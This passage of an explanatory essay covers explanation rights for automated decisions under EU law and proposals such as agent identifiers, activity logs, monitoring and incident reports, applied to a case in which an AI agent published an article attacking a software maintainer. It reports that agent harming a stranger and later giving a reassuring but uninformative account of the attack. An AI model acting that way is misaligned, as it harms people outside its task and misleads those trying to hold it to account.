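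An Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract tested what that phrase means. A mobile operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which didn't adequately explain it. A Vienna court held that the customer should receive at least the data and the mathematical formula behind the score, according to CDBF, a Swiss center for banking and financial law.

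The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on February 27, 2025, that an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation of an automated credit assessment. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may also be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result.

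Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least 60 points, and a customer has 54. The lender could explain that its records show one year at the customer's current address, and that three years would have raised the score to 62. A customer who has lived there for four years would then know which mistake to correct. A formula with 40 variables would probably not help them much. Anyone with access to the system can check the lender's explanation by changing the address entry and rerunning the calculation.

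Companies often object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might escape it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses this gap by covering decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person was involved. Someone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit assessment, but it excludes critical infrastructure, including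 systems that manage road traffic.

In December 2026, these laws are at different stages:

- The GDPR rights have applied since 2018, and the 2025 judgment tells national courts how to interpret them.
- Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have applied, as the law firm Cobalt notes. Among other things, AI systems that interact directly with people must be designed to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.
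- Article 86 is probably not usable yet. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the obligations for the listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on a system counting as high-risk, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, gives the 2027 date for the rules on the listed systems as a whole.

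None of this would help the cyclist, because a car's hard braking is not a decision about them in the sense of Article 22, and the car may have no personal data about them.

### Identifiers, logs and incident reports for AI agents

An AI agent can affect a stranger without making a formal decision about them, and the stranger may not know whom to ask for an explanation. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed several ways to make agents more visible to the people and institutions they deal with. These researchers and others have since developed the proposals in more detail.

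An *agent identifier* is a label that an AI agent attaches to its messages, website requests, code contributions and other actions so that recipients can recognize that an AI agent is acting and which one. The label can also point to details such as the underlying model, any safety certificates and an address for complaints. To prevent forgery, the issuer could sign the label cryptographically, and a website could check the signature before letting the agent in. Each running copy of an agent would need its own identifier, because two copies of the same model can have different deployers and instructions.

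An identifier alone doesn't show who is responsible, so a further proposal is to link it to a legal identity. A registrar might check a deployer's passport or company registration before issuing the identifier, and could keep the deployer's name private unless someone had a good reason to see it.

*Activity logs* record what an agent received and did, including the instructions from its deployer. They can show afterwards whether a person ordered an action. Chan and colleagues also discuss real-time monitoring, which could flag or block an action before it does harm. They suggest that firms supplying computing power or online services could carry out some of these measures for agents that people run on their own computers.

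An *incident reporting* system would collect accounts of harm from the people affected, and perhaps from other agents. One volunteer's complaint about a strange article might look like a private quarrel, but ten similar complaints about the same agent or agent software would be hard to dismiss.

Developers now disclose little of this. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them. Most of the agents did not identify themselves as AI to outsiders by default. The Index measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test, both in the Index and to third parties.

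### The matplotlib case under these proposals

| | Pedestrian near a robotaxi in California | Shambaugh in February 2026 | Shambaugh under the agent proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a machine is acting | Usually obvious | On the agent's website | Attached to each contribution |
| A reason afterwards | Only the DMV can demand one | The agent's own account | Logs, if someone kept them and would release them |
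| A person to reach | The company, with no deadline for an answer | Nobody for six days | The deployer, perhaps through a registrar |
| A way to stop or exclude it | None | He could close its contributions | Websites could refuse its identifier |

Better notice would have changed little, because Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an agent. A link to the deployer would have helped most, because he could have complained on the first day, and the deployer might have found it harder to ignore a complaint that named them.

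Logs could have shown whether the deployer ordered the attack. Logs on the deployer's own computer would be weak evidence, because the deployer could edit them. Records from the companies whose models the agent used would be better, because any order to attack Shambaugh would probably have passed through one of those companies to reach the model. But the deployer switched between several companies, so an investigator would have needed records from all of them.

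Stopping the agent would still have been difficult. GitHub could have refused its identifier, but that would not have shut down the program or removed the article.

European law might not have filled the gap. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and that exclusion may apply to whoever ran this agent as a "social experiment". Article 22 of the GDPR is also a poor fit, because an article attacking someone is not much like a refusal of credit, the kind of automated decision it covers.

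### Cost, privacy and evasion

Registering every agent would cost money, and most agents will never attack anyone. In the earlier example, 200,000 agents together attack 20 strangers a month. If registration cost a dollar per agent per month, each attack that became traceable would cost $10,000, or nearly $20,000 if half the attackers avoided registration. That is a lot to spend on tracing a nasty blog post, but not a serious fraud. Identifiers would also help with more common problems such as spam, so only part of the cost should be attributed to tracing attacks.

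Companies can spend a lot on reports that aren't useful. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every time the automation disengaged, including routine and precautionary cases. The DMV dropped this requirement because the reports gave it no meaningful insight into safety, and now asks about failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. Requiring developers to hand over all agent logs could be just as unhelpful. It would be cheaper to store the logs for a fixed period and have someone read them only after a complaint.

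Privacy is a more serious objection. Some people, such as whistleblowers who use an agent to publish documents, have good reasons to run one anonymously. The logs of an agent that manages someone's email will also contain other people's secrets. As a compromise based on the EU court's approach to trade secrets, deployers could give their names to a trusted body that decides case by case whether to reveal them. But a registry of names would attract hackers and governments, and a slow decision would be little help to someone whose reputation is already suffering.

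Anyone who wants to harass people will try to avoid registration. Identifiers could even help such a person avoid suspicion. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 contributors to a software project are agents, and 80 of those start to carry identifiers. Agents were 10% of all contributors, but they are only about 2% of the 920 without identifiers. Honest newcomers would face less suspicion, but so would the 20 unidentified agents.

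This objection applies most strongly to malicious deployers. The person who ran MJ Rathbun seems more likely to have been careless, and careless people tend to leave default settings alone. If OpenClaw had come with an identifier and a contact address switched on, this deployer might well have left them on. Websites could also encourage identification by giving unidentified automated accounts fewer privileges, though they would first have to detect which accounts are automated.

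A duty to give reasons can also produce statements that reassure people without informing them, just as some explanations in the experiments raised trust without making it more accurate. MJ Rathbun's account of the attack had this weakness. The explanation in the credit example is better because the customer can use it to find a mistake and a court can test it. A robotaxi company's account of a hard stop could meet a similar standard if it named the object the software had detected and the DMV checked this against the video. The DMV can already ask for this information and the video, but the company would still not have to explain the stop to the cyclist.
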